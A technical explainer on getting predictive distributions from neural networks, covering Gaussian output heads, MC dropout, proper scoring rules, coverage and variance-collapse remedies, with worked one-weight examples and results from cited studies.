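# Gaussian outputs, dropout sampling and last-layer Laplace approximations: three ways to get a predictive distribution from a neural network

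## Predictive distributions and how they are scored

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the function's outputs come close to known examples. A standard network that predicts a quantity such as temperature returns one value for each input. A predictive distribution instead gives probabilities for all the possible outputs, for example as a curve centred near 1 °C with some spread to either side. Several methods can produce one from a network with little extra computation. A Gaussian output head returns a mean and a standard deviation. Monte Carlo dropout, or MC dropout, makes predictions with a kind of random noise that most networks use only in training. A last-layer Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian distribution over the weights of the final layer after training.

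The spread of a forecast matters when a decision depends on more than the most likely value. A road crew that hears "1 °C overnight" cannot tell whether to put down salt. If the forecast is a normal distribution centred on 1 °C, the chance of frost is about 2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C and about 37% with a standard deviation of 3 °C. A single predicted value can also be one that never occurs. Squared error, the usual training loss, is smallest on average at the mean of the possible outcomes, so a network trained on it will predict an intermediate level for a river that either floods or stays low. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) argue in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that forecasts should be probability distributions because they reduce uncertainty but seldom remove it.

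### Where the randomness enters

A network with a Gaussian output head computes a mean and a standard deviation deterministically, and a sample is the mean plus the standard deviation times a standard normal draw. Dropout randomizes the hidden units, the intermediate quantities between input and output. Each run switches off a random selection of them, so a hundred runs on one input give a hundred somewhat different outputs. The last-layer Laplace approximation computes the hidden units deterministically and randomly varies only the weights that combine them into the output.

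All three methods can produce samples, so the same scores can be used for all of them. Bülte, Scholl and Kutyniok (2025), in *Probabilistic Neural Operators for Functional Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the methods this way on networks that solve differential equations and forecast temperature, drawing 100 samples from each method. They trained the dropout baseline on an ordinary loss and built the Laplace approximation around ordinarily trained weights, but they trained the Gaussian head on a score of its samples instead of its usual loss.

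### Data noise and model uncertainty

Data noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is variation in the output that remains however much data one collects. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about which function is right, and more data can reduce it. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn that this distinction is a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind, depending on the class of model and the inputs it receives. For example, in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate deterministic simulations, where the present state and the settings determine the future exactly and all remaining uncertainty is about the model. In one simulation, however, a laser moved back and forth through a quantum fluid,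 and the network did not receive the time, which determines the laser's position in its cycle. When the state of the fluid does not reveal that position, the missing input acts as data noise.

A model with a single weight shows both kinds in one formula. Let y = wx + ε, where the noise ε is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose there are N observations, all at x = 1, with an average of 2. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution over w before any data. Take a normal prior with mean 0 and precision 1, precision being the inverse of the variance. (For someone who only wants the single best w, such a prior amounts to weight decay, the common penalty on large weights.) Multiplying the prior by the probability of the data gives the posterior, the distribution over w after the data, which is proportional to

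exp(−½w²) × exp(−½N(w − 2)²).

Collecting the powers of w turns this into a normal distribution with mean 2N/(N+1) and variance 1/(N+1). A prediction at a new x then averages over every value of w, weighted by its posterior density:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw.

The result is again normal, with

mean 2Nx/(N+1) and variance 1 + x²/(N+1).

The 1 is data noise, which stays the same however many observations there are. The second term is model uncertainty. It shrinks as N grows, and it grows with x² because an error in the slope w changes the prediction more when x is further from zero. After 9 observations, the predictive variance is 1.1 at x = 1 and 11 at x = 10. After 99, it is 1.01 and 2. Real networks have no such exact answer, so this example is useful for checking each method.

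A Gaussian output head trained in the usual way captures only the first term. Training produces one set of weights, and the standard deviation describes how far the observations scatter around the mean that those weights give. Hauberg likewise notes in *Bayesian deep learning* (lecture slides, August 2026) that any single best fit with Gaussian noise captures the observation noise, which is valuable, but gives no sign of when to distrust the prediction.

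MC dropout and the last-layer Laplace approximation estimate the second term. Both take a network trained on an ordinary loss and measure how much its output changes when part of the network varies. In regression, the data noise has to be modelled separately, for instance by adding a constant variance at the end. The Laplace approximation also treats the hidden units as known, so it leaves out any uncertainty about them. Gillis and Trappenberg say MC dropout captures both kinds of uncertainty, but their survey centres on classification, where every run returns a probability for each class and so already includes some data noise.

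On noisy measurements, a noise-only head and a dropout network with no noise term estimate different quantities, so which one looks better depends largely on which quantity is larger in the test data. On a noise-free simulation, the head has only the network's own errors to learn from, so its standard deviation estimates the typical misfit on the training set.

### Scores for a whole distribution

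A scoring rule assigns a number S(P, y) to a forecast distribution P once the outcome y is known. Some authors let high scores be good; here, as in Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, lower is better. The rule is proper if, when outcomes really follow a distribution Q, no forecast has a lower expected score than Q itself:

E S(Q, Y) ≤ E S(P, Y), with Y drawn from Q.

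A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can get her best expected score only by reporting exactly the distribution she believes.

The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is minus the logarithm of the density p that the forecast gave to the outcome, −log p(y). For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ it is

NLL = ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

Bülte and colleagues apply this formula to the mean and variance of each method's samples at every grid point, even where the samples are not Gaussian. Two forecasts with the same mean and variance therefore get the same score, even if their distributions have different shapes.

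The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, works on the cumulative distribution F, where F(t) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than t. It has two equivalent forms:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

Here 1{t ≥ y} is 1 when t has reached the outcome and 0 before, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The second form is the average miss minus half the average distance between two draws. It is in the units of the observation, and for a single-valued forecast it is just the absolute error, so a deterministic network and a probabilistic one can go on the same scale. For a normal forecast, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a closed form. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and φ and Φ for the standard normal density and cumulative distribution, it is, in the lower-is-better direction,

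CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ].

Suppose the forecast has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the outcome is 3. Then z = 1 and the bracketed term is 0.683 + 0.484 − 0.564, so the CRPS is about 0.60. A point prediction of 2 would have scored 1. Other forecasts for the same outcome score as follows.

| Forecast for an outcome of 3 | CRPS | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 2, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.94 | 48.6 |
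| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 2 | 0.66 | 1.7 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 1.81 | 2.5 |

The overconfident forecast in the first row has a better CRPS than the vague one in the last row, but a far worse NLL. As the standard deviation shrinks towards zero, the CRPS approaches the absolute error, which is 1 here, while the NLL grows without limit. A very high NLL with a reasonable CRPS is therefore a typical sign of variances that are much too small.

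Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even over infinitely many cases, and that one has to choose the score to suit the use. Gneiting and Raftery give an example using 16,015 records of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest in 2000. Five runs of a weather model gave a mean and a spread for each record, but the spread was too small, with the typical error 1.55 times as large. Gneiting and Raftery turned each forecast into a normal distribution and multiplied its standard deviation by a common factor. The best factor was 1.62 by CRPS and 2.41 by NLL. The two differ because the best factor for the NLL is the root mean square of the errors in units of the spread, so a few cases where the five runs agreed closely and were all wrong can raise it a lot. An improper score, which rewards the density itself instead of its logarithm, did much worse.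 Its best factor was 0.05, which made the already overconfident forecasts nearly certain.

When the output is a vector or a whole field, such as temperature over Europe, averaging the CRPS over grid points checks each point separately. As Greenbury and colleagues note, that is a test of the marginal distributions and not of the joint one. A forecast in which neighbouring towns warm and cool independently can score as well as one in which they move together. The energy score extends the CRPS by replacing absolute differences with distances between whole fields:

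ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

The sample estimate of the energy score is the average distance from a sample to the observation, minus half the average distance between different samples. It needs at least two samples but no formula for the density, so it suits dropout well. The energy score was already known to be strictly proper for vectors, and Bülte and colleagues proved that it is also strictly proper for functions in a separable Hilbert space, a setting that covers most solutions of differential equations.

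### Coverage and interval width

Coverage is easier to explain to a user than any of these scores. For a level of 95%, take the interval [l, u] from the forecast's 2.5% quantile to its 97.5% quantile, and count how often the truth lands inside. Over n cases,

coverage = (1/n) Σ 1{lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ} and width = (1/n) Σ (uᵢ − lᵢ).

Coverage of 95% intervals should be close to 95%, but a forecaster can achieve that while knowing very little. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, each outcome is normal with variance 1 around a mean that itself varies from case to case, with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster sees the current mean and uses it. Another ignores it and issues the same long-run distribution every time, with mean 0 and variance 2. Both have correct coverage at every level, but the first forecaster's 95% intervals are 3.9 wide and the second's are 5.5, because only the first uses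 information about the current case. Gneiting and colleagues recommend maximising sharpness, meaning narrowness, "subject to calibration". Narrowness is not a merit in intervals that miss too often. Widths are comparable only at equal coverage, so Bülte and colleagues mark no winner for width in their results.

Among intervals with equal coverage, the one that is narrowest on average is not necessarily the best. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose volatility depends on its latest value and made 100,000 forecasts with each of three kinds of 95% interval. They used the interval score, which is the interval's width plus, when the outcome falls outside the interval, 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the nearest endpoint. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so the multiplier is 40.

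| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles given the latest value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Long-run quantiles, ignoring the latest value | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Built for the smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The last interval reduces its average width by shrinking to a single point exactly when the series is most volatile. It therefore misses when misses do the most harm, and neither average shows this.

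Coverage also depends on whether the target is the noise-free value or a new noisy observation. In the one-weight example with 99 observations, the weight has a posterior standard deviation of 0.1, so a 95% interval at x = 1 that accounts only for uncertainty in the weight extends 0.196 to either side of the mean. This interval has a 95% chance of containing the noise-free value wx, but about a 15% chance of containing a new noisy observation.

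## Learning a mean and a variance at the output

A Gaussian output head replaces the last layer of an ordinary network with two layers side by side. Both take the same hidden units h. One projection, a weighted sum plus a constant, gives the mean μ, and the other gives a raw number r:

μ = a·h + b and r = c·h + d.

Since r can be negative and a variance cannot, one more function has to make it positive. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CAAL*, a method for choosing which air-pollution samples to measure, use the softplus function and add a small constant:

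σ² = log(1 + eʳ) + 10⁻⁶.

An r of 5 gives a variance of about 5.007, an r of 0 gives 0.693 and an r of −5 gives 0.0067. The constant keeps the standard deviation from falling below 0.001. A network that predicts many values at once, such as the temperature at every grid point, outputs a mean and a variance for each one.

Training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), averaged over the training examples, a method David Nix and Andreas Weigend proposed in 1994. The NLL of a normal distribution is an explicit formula in μ and σ², so its gradient can be computed exactly, without drawing random samples from the distribution.

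With z for the standard normal draw, a sample from the trained head is

y = μ + σz.

The network runs once per input, and drawing a thousand samples then takes only a thousand values of z. When the output is a field, each value in it gets its own independent z, so neighbouring points vary independently.

Writing the sample as μ + σz, which is called reparametrised sampling, matters during training only if the loss is computed from samples. Gradient descent then requires the derivatives of the loss with respect to μ and σ, which a generator that only returned a draw from the right normal distribution would not provide. In μ + σz the randomness is all in z, so the derivative of the sample is 1 with respect to μ and z with respect to σ. Bülte and colleagues need this because they train their head on the energy score of its samples. Training with the Gaussian NLL or the closed-form CRPS does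 not require it. Prediction requires no gradients, so any method of drawing normal numbers works.

### What the variance measures

In the one-weight example, such a head has the mean wx and a single adjustable variance, and is trained without a prior on the N observations at x = 1, whose noise has variance 1. Training sets w to the average of the observations and the variance to their average squared distance from that average, whose expected value is 1 − 1/N. The learned variance is therefore close to 1 for nearly every N, at about 0.89 after 9 observations and 0.99 after 99. It leaves out the uncertainty about w. After 9 observations, that uncertainty raises the exact variance to 1.1 at x = 1 and to 11 at x = 10, while the head gives about 0.89 at both.

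The small shortfall below 1 arises because the same observations are used to fit the mean and to measure the scatter around it. With N = 1 the shortfall is total, because the mean goes through the only observation and the best variance is therefore zero.

Letting the variance depend on the input does not fix the problem at x = 10, because the loss has no term for regions without data. In *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) fitted 500 points from a wavy curve whose noise grew with x. The fitted mean was almost perfect, but the fitted variance was much too small within the range of the data and did not rise outside it.

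In larger networks, the variance often rises on unfamiliar inputs, but not reliably. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* ("heteroskedastic" means that the noise varies with the input), Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict ten properties of small molecules. They then compared the variances on familiar molecules with those on molecules from another collection. Depending on the property, a randomly chosen unfamiliar molecule had a higher variance than a randomly chosen familiar one between 68% and 93% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

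### How a large variance weakens the mean's gradient

Write v for the variance σ². Apart from a constant, the loss on one example is

L = ½ log v + (y − μ)²/(2v).

Only the second term contains μ, so

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y)/v.

The derivative for the variance is

∂L/∂v = (v − (y − μ)²)/(2v²),

which is zero when v equals the squared error. Now take two examples that both have an error of 1, one with a variance of 0.1 and the other with a variance of 10. The gradients for their means have sizes 10 and 0.1, a hundredfold difference. Training on half the squared error would give both a gradient of 1.

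This is sensible if the second example really is noisy, since a noisy observation contains little information about the mean. But the network may not have learned that part of the function yet. The variance output rises to match the squared error in either case, and the larger variance then slows the learning that would have reduced the error.

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer et al., 2022) describes this as the rich getting richer. If v equals the squared error, the mean's gradient becomes (μ − y)/(μ − y)² = 1/(μ − y). An example with an error of 0.01 then has a gradient of 100, while one with an error of 1 has a gradient of 1. With squared-error loss, the gradient is instead largest for the examples with the largest errors.

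Seitzer and colleagues' main demonstration used a very easy function, a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates. The same kind of network trained on the NLL still fitted part of the wave badly after 10 million. It first found roughly the best straight line, with a variance to match the residuals, and then began to fit the curve from the left. As the variance shrank there, points on the rest of the wave had less and less weight in training. Expressed as the probability of picking each point for training, the weight of points in the badly fitted region fell from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

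*Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same gradients for imbalanced regression, where some target values are rare in the training data, and also finds that a large variance suppresses the update of the mean.

### Reweighting the mean's gradient

Seitzer and colleagues proposed multiplying each example's loss by v^β, with β between 0 and 1. Training treats this factor as a fixed number and takes no derivative through it, so that the network cannot lower the loss by changing the weights themselves. The mean's gradient becomes

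(μ − y)/v^(1−β),

while the best variance is still the squared error. For the two examples above, each with an error of 1, the sizes are as follows.

| Loss | Gradient at variance 0.1 | Gradient at variance 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL (β = 0) | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 10 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With β = 0.5, networks fitted the sine wave without difficulty. In a simulated robot task, predicting how an object moves when a gripper handles it, the root mean square error fell from 0.00163 with the NLL to 0.00096, and the likelihood improved too. Training with squared error gave 0.00103. In a simpler sliding task, the NLL network had given high variances to a fraction of the data, so those examples had almost no effect on training. They were the most important examples because they captured the non-trivial physical interactions.

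The gains varied. With β = 0.5, the error was statistically as good as the best method's on seven of 12 standard regression datasets. The same was true of the NLL on five and of squared error on all 12. For estimating depth from photographs, β = 0.5 lowered the error slightly but made the likelihood worse. Losses based on Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, generally gave better likelihoods than β-NLL but often less accurate means. Detlefsen and colleagues had used that distribution in 2019 to allow for uncertainty about the variance.

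Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, went further and trained the mean exactly as if the variance output did not exist. They made two changes:

- They multiplied the mean's gradient by v, which turns it into μ − y, the gradient of half the squared error.
- They stopped the variance's gradient at the variance head, so that it never altered the shared hidden layers.

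The mean and the shared layers then get the same updates as in a network without a variance head, provided both networks start from the same weights and use the same random choices. The two networks therefore make the same mean predictions, and Stirn and colleagues call such a model "faithful". With β-NLL at β = 1, the gradient for the mean is also that of squared error, but the gradient from the variance head can still change the shared layers.

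In one of their tests, nearly all of the 500 points lay between x = 2.5 and x = 7.5, with one isolated point on each side. The ordinary NLL network missed the point at x = 9.5 by a wide margin and gave it a large variance. Setting β = 0.5 reduced this problem but did not eliminate it, while the faithful network fitted both isolated points. The differences were also large on some real data. For the resistance of yacht hulls, the error in standardised units was 0.657 with the NLL and 0.0226 with the faithful method.

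The guarantee covers only the mean. On the Boston housing data, the faithful network had the best mean of all the methods that learned a variance, but its NLL on held-out data was 17.4, compared with 2.0 for the ordinary head and 0.97 for a constant variance of 1. Stirn and colleagues still counted this as a win on likelihood because they excluded the constant-variance network and every method with a significantly worse mean.

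The method also forces the variance head to use hidden units trained only for the mean, which may not carry information about inputs that affect the noise but not the mean. In the tests by Jordahn and colleagues, the faithful method had a worse NLL than the ordinary head on all ten molecular properties, even after they corrected the overall scale of both. Jiang and colleagues compromised by training the mean head on squared error and letting the variance loss reach the shared layers with a weight of 0.1.

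### When the variance goes to zero

Reweighting does not help when the network fits its training data too well. A modern network often has enough weights to fit every training point exactly, including the noise. Each point is then like the one-weight example with N = 1. With no error left, the loss is ½ log v, which falls by 1.15 for every tenfold decrease in v and has no minimum. Its gradient with respect to v is 1/(2v), so training pushes v towards zero more strongly as v shrinks. A floor such as 10⁻⁶ keeps the loss finite but leaves the variance far too small for new data.

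Penalties on large weights can help, but Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, show that both outputs need one. They replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions, so that their results would not depend on the architecture, and proved that the negative log-likelihood alone has no finite minimum. Penalising only one output does not fix this. If only the variance is penalised, the mean can pass through every point, and a variance that is uniformly tiny is smooth and so incurs no penalty. If only the mean is penalised, the variance can drop to zero wherever the mean happens to equal an observation, which will happen somewhere even if the mean is flat.

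The mean follows the main pattern and the variance follows the noise only in a fairly narrow range of penalties between these extremes. The borders of this range can be sharp, and a small penalty on the mean may be enough to turn a curve that goes through every point into a flat line, with all the variation in the data counted as noise.

Searching for two penalties on a grid is expensive. In earlier work, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, had suggested a search along a single line. With γ between 0 and 1, and relative to a likelihood of weight 1, the penalties on that line work out as

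γ²/(1 − γ) for the mean network and γ for the variance network.

Their theory indicated that this line always crosses the good range. Trying 20 values of γ takes 20 training runs, where a full grid would take 400. On a climate-model dataset, the chosen network had a mean squared error of 0.29, against 0.49 for β-NLL. The gaps on some smaller datasets were very large, but the β-NLL results there varied widely between runs, so those gaps reflect the instability of that setup more than the typical difference. On power-plant data the two were nearly equal.

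Stopping the training early is a simpler form of regularisation, but the mean and the variance then have to share one stopping time. In *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, Regier (2026) trained a network with a Gaussian head to infer 200 unknown quantities from 10,000 simulated examples. The mean's error on new data kept falling until the 337th pass through the training data, while the variances became steadily more overconfident. The validation likelihood was highest at pass 278, when the mean was still improving and the variances were already overconfident.

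### Fitting the variance on other data

Regier's explanation is that the variance should learn from errors on data that the mean has not seen. If μ̂ is the fitted mean at a training input, y the training observation and y′ a new observation at the same input, then

E(y′ − μ̂)² − E(y − μ̂)² = 2 Cov(y, μ̂).

The more closely the mean follows the training observations, the more the training errors understate the errors on new data. In the one-weight example, the covariance between the fitted mean and each training observation is 1/N. The expected squared error is 1 − 1/N on the training observations and 1 + 1/N on new ones, or 0.89 and 1.11 when N is 9. The error on new observations is close to the exact predictive variance of 1.1. A variance fitted to errors on unseen data therefore includes the typical error of the mean as well as the noise, but only for inputs like those in the data. At x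 = 10, the fitted variance would still be about 1.1, while the exact predictive variance is 11.

To get such errors without giving up training data, Regier splits the data into ten parts and trains ten mean networks, each leaving out a different part. Every example then has an error from a network that was not trained on it, and a separate network learns the variance from these errors. As a check, the squared error divided by the predicted variance should average 1. On three synthetic problems, this average was within a few percent of 1 in all cases but one, where it was 1.15. Ordinary training gave values as high as 1.51.

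Jordahn and colleagues use a method that takes less computation and also works on networks someone else has trained. They take a network trained on squared error, freeze it, and fit the variance on held-out examples. (Nix and Weigend did something similar in 1994 with a shallow network.) Each hidden layer gets a small head, a weighted sum followed by softplus. The final forecast is an equally weighted mixture of the resulting normal distributions, which have the same mean but different variances.

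The earlier layers matter because the last layer was often a poor input on its own. For ten of 13 prediction tasks, a small nonlinear network on the last layer could make up the difference, so that layer usually still contained the information, but a weighted sum could not extract it. The nonlinear network failed badly when its weight decay was wrong, whereas the mixture of simple heads was much less sensitive to weight decay. For one of the molecular energies, 200 held-out molecules were enough for the mixture to beat jointly trained heads, although the training set had 110,000 molecules.

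The table compares this method with an ordinary head trained on the NLL. "Rescaled" means Jordahn and colleagues multiplied all its variances by one constant, chosen on the held-out data. Lower values are better throughout. An NLL can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.

| Task | Mean absolute error, joint training | Mean absolute error, mean only | NLL, joint | NLL, joint and rescaled | NLL, variance fitted afterwards |
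|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of a molecule's highest occupied orbital | 25.4 | 26.6 | 281 | −1.94 | −1.96 |
| Internal energy of a molecule at 0 K | 5.89 | 5.64 | 28.5 | −2.93 | −3.46 |
| Age from a photograph of a face | 4.86 | 4.88 | 27.4 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| California house prices | 0.291 | 0.308 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

An NLL of 281 means that the typical (root mean square) error was more than 20 predicted standard deviations. Rescaling by a single constant corrected most of this, so the predicted variances were mostly right relative to one another but far too small. The house-price network shows little variance collapse, probably because its training stopped before it could fit every point exactly.

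On house prices and one of the molecular properties, β-NLL, also rescaled, did better than fitting the variance afterwards, with an NLL of 0.43 on house prices. For four of the molecular energies, the jointly trained heads were also much better at giving unfamiliar molecules a higher variance. The main advantage of fitting the variance afterwards is that it needs no retraining. Jordahn and colleagues did this for two chemistry models that had each learned from 100 million molecules. Compared with a constant variance, it lowered the NLL from 0.29 to −1.36 for one model and from −0.35 to −1.94 for the other.

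### Whether joint training still harms the mean

The table also shows similar errors in the predicted mean for joint and separate training, with joint training sometimes ahead, despite the older complaint that learning a variance makes the mean worse. Jordahn and colleagues generally did not see the optimisation failure that Seitzer, Stirn and their colleagues had emphasised. They suspect that many reported failures came from stopping training when the validation NLL was best. The variance starts to collapse while the mean is still improving, so stopping at that point leaves the mean only partly trained. They trained their own networks until the mean stopped improving, then corrected the variance.

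Regier's run supports part of this, since the stopping point chosen by likelihood was too early for the mean. But a similar network trained only on squared error reached a lower error than the joint network did at any point in training, so joint training itself also made the mean less accurate. Early stopping cannot explain the poor fit to the sine wave either, because it remained after 10 million updates.

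Network size and the kind of data probably explain much of the disagreement. Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks and higher learning rates tended to do better on the sine wave. The failure they describe is most likely when the noise is very small in some regions and the network is slow to learn others, because the variances then differ by a large factor. Jordahn and colleagues used large modern architectures on data where this failure seems to have mattered little. But the variance collapse appeared in their molecule and face networks with every joint training method they tried, including β-NLL and the faithful method. For a large network, correcting the variance on held-out data therefore looks more important than changing the loss. Comparing the network's mean with that of a network trained on squared error alone will show whether the loss also needs changing.

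## Sampling by dropout at prediction time

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting, because a network that loses random hidden units at every training step cannot rely too heavily on any one combination of them. MC dropout continues this at prediction time:

1. Choose a dropout rate p, the probability of switching a unit off. For every training example, draw a fresh mask of zeros and ones, multiply the units by it, and divide by 1 − p so that their average size stays the same.
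2. Train on an ordinary loss such as squared error, usually with weight decay.
3. For a new input, run the network T times with a fresh mask each time, which gives the outputs f₁ to f_T.
4. Take their mean as the prediction and their variance as the measure of model uncertainty:

f̄ = (1/T) Σ fₜ and s² = (1/T) Σ (fₜ − f̄)².

Steps 1 and 2 are ordinary dropout training, so the method also works on a network trained with dropout for other reasons. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016), which made the method popular, used 1,000 runs for its plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, the relative error of s is about 1/√(2T), or 22% with 10 runs and 7% with 100. More runs reduce only this sampling error. In *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*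 (2026), raising T from 1 to 50 brought no consistent improvement in calibration.

Drawing a whole curve instead of a band requires using the same dropout mask for every input, so that each mask gives one function. Sampling a new mask at every input gives the same mean and variance at each point, but neighbouring points of a draw then come from different functions.

### The variational reading

Gal and Ghahramani's contribution was an argument that these runs approximate Bayesian inference. The exact posterior over the weights of a large network is out of reach. Variational inference replaces it with the closest member q of some simpler family of distributions, where "closest" refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Finding that member amounts to minimising

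−Σ E log p(yₙ | xₙ, W) + KL(q ‖ prior),

where the expectation is over weights W drawn from q, and the sum runs over the training examples. The first term is small when weights drawn from q fit the data, and the second is small when q stays near the prior.

For dropout, the family consists of weight matrices in which each column is zero with fixed probability p and the nonzero values are adjustable. Setting a column to zero is equivalent to switching off the unit that feeds it, so drawing one mask per training example gives an unbiased estimate of the first term, which for Gaussian noise is squared error up to constants. The KL term is approximately weight decay. Dropout training with weight decay therefore approximately minimises the variational objective, and each run with a fresh mask uses weights drawn from q. Gal and Ghahramani derived this for a deep Gaussian process, which is a layered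 version of the Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a model that puts a probability distribution directly on functions.

Their model also contains observation noise with a precision τ, so the variance of a new observation is

Var(y | x) ≈ s² + 1/τ.

The noise precision is tied to the settings used in training. With λ for the weight decay, N for the number of examples and l² for the prior precision,

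τ = (1 − p) l² / (2Nλ).

A weight decay chosen for other reasons can therefore imply an implausible noise level. *Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, contains an example with about 200 measurements of solar irradiance and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The implied precision was 2,500 times l², or a noise standard deviation of 0.02 on standardised data for l = 1. The resulting intervals were much too narrow over the missing sections of the record. Gal notes that variational methods underestimate model uncertainty unless the true posterior belongs to the chosen family. For their benchmark tests, Gal and Ghahramani instead chose the τ with the best likelihood on validation data.

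### Leaving out the noise term

Many implementations return only the variance of the runs, s², and omit the noise variance, 1/τ. When measurements are noisy, this can make the predictive distribution far too narrow. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the mean of the runs is exactly right, and the runs have a standard deviation of 0.2. A 95% interval computed from the runs alone extends 0.39 to either side and contains only about 30% of new observations. The expected NLL is 11.8. Adding the noise variance reduces it to 1.42 and raises the coverage to about 95%.

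The same problem arises when the interval comes from quantiles. *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (2020) describes the common practice of making 200 dropout predictions and discarding the top and bottom 2.5%. Such an interval describes the noise-free function unless each prediction includes a draw of the noise. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) adds the data noise to the dropout band before counting how many test observations fall inside it. *Prediction intervals for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) credits Zhu and Laptev with another remedy, estimating the noise from errors on held-out data. Those errors also include the error of the fitted mean, so adding s² to this estimate counts part of the model uncertainty twice.

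The noise term also accounts for much of dropout's success on early benchmarks. On the Boston housing data, Gal and Ghahramani's dropout network had an NLL of 2.46, against 2.57 for probabilistic backpropagation, a method designed for Bayesian networks. When they set the dropout rate to zero, leaving only a well-chosen constant noise variance, the NLL was 2.59, nearly as good as probabilistic backpropagation's. The dropout masks improved the NLL and also lowered the typical error from 3.07 to 2.97.

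### A spread that need not shrink with data

In the one-weight example, let dropout act on the single input with p = 0.1, and train without weight decay on the N observations at x = 1, whose average is 2. The output for a weight w is wx/0.9 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Its mean at x = 1 is w and its variance is w²/9, so apart from a constant the expected squared error is

(2 − w)² + w²/9.

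The minimum is at w = 1.8. A run then returns 2x if the mask keeps the input and 0 if it does not, which gives a mean of 1.8x and a variance of

p(1 − p) · 2² · x² = 0.36x².

This formula does not depend on N, whereas the exact variance due to the unknown weight, x²/(N + 1), shrinks towards zero as N grows. To match it, the dropout rate would have to be about 0.026 after 9 observations and 0.0025 after 99. The mean also stays at 1.8x however much data arrives, although this bias is negligible in a network with many units.

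Weight decay does not make the dropout variance shrink as data accumulate. If the strength of the decay is set by the same fixed prior as in the exact solution, a run whose mask keeps the input returns 2N/(N + 1) at x = 1 instead of 2. The penalty has less influence as N increases, so the weight grows and the dropout variance grows with it.

| Observations | Exact variance from the weight, at x = 1 | Dropout, no weight decay | Dropout, weight decay from the prior |
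|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The main objection to MC dropout as a measure of model uncertainty is that its spread depends on the dropout rate and the size of the weights, and need not shrink as evidence accumulates. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, for any architecture and any loss, duplicating the whole dataset does not change the dropout distribution if the dropout rate and regulariser stay the same. In the one-weight example with 9 observations, a Bayesian who counted the copies as new observations would reduce the variance at x = 1 from 0.1 to 0.053. Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived", since real data rarely arrive as exact copies, but it rules out any general guarantee that the spread shrinks.

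Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the case of a linear layer with K units of equal weight. If the average observation is ȳ, the variance of the runs is

K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)².

With K = 1 this is the result above. Besides omitting N, the formula has no term for the noise in the data, and it depends on ȳ², so larger predictions get larger uncertainties. Verdoja and Kyrki checked it with 500 units and 3,200 observations with an average of 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the predicted variance was 0.050. The measured variance was 0.058 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 when the standard deviation was 10. The actual uncertainty about an average of 3,200 such observations is a hundred times larger in the second case, with a variance of about 0.03 compared with about 0.0003.

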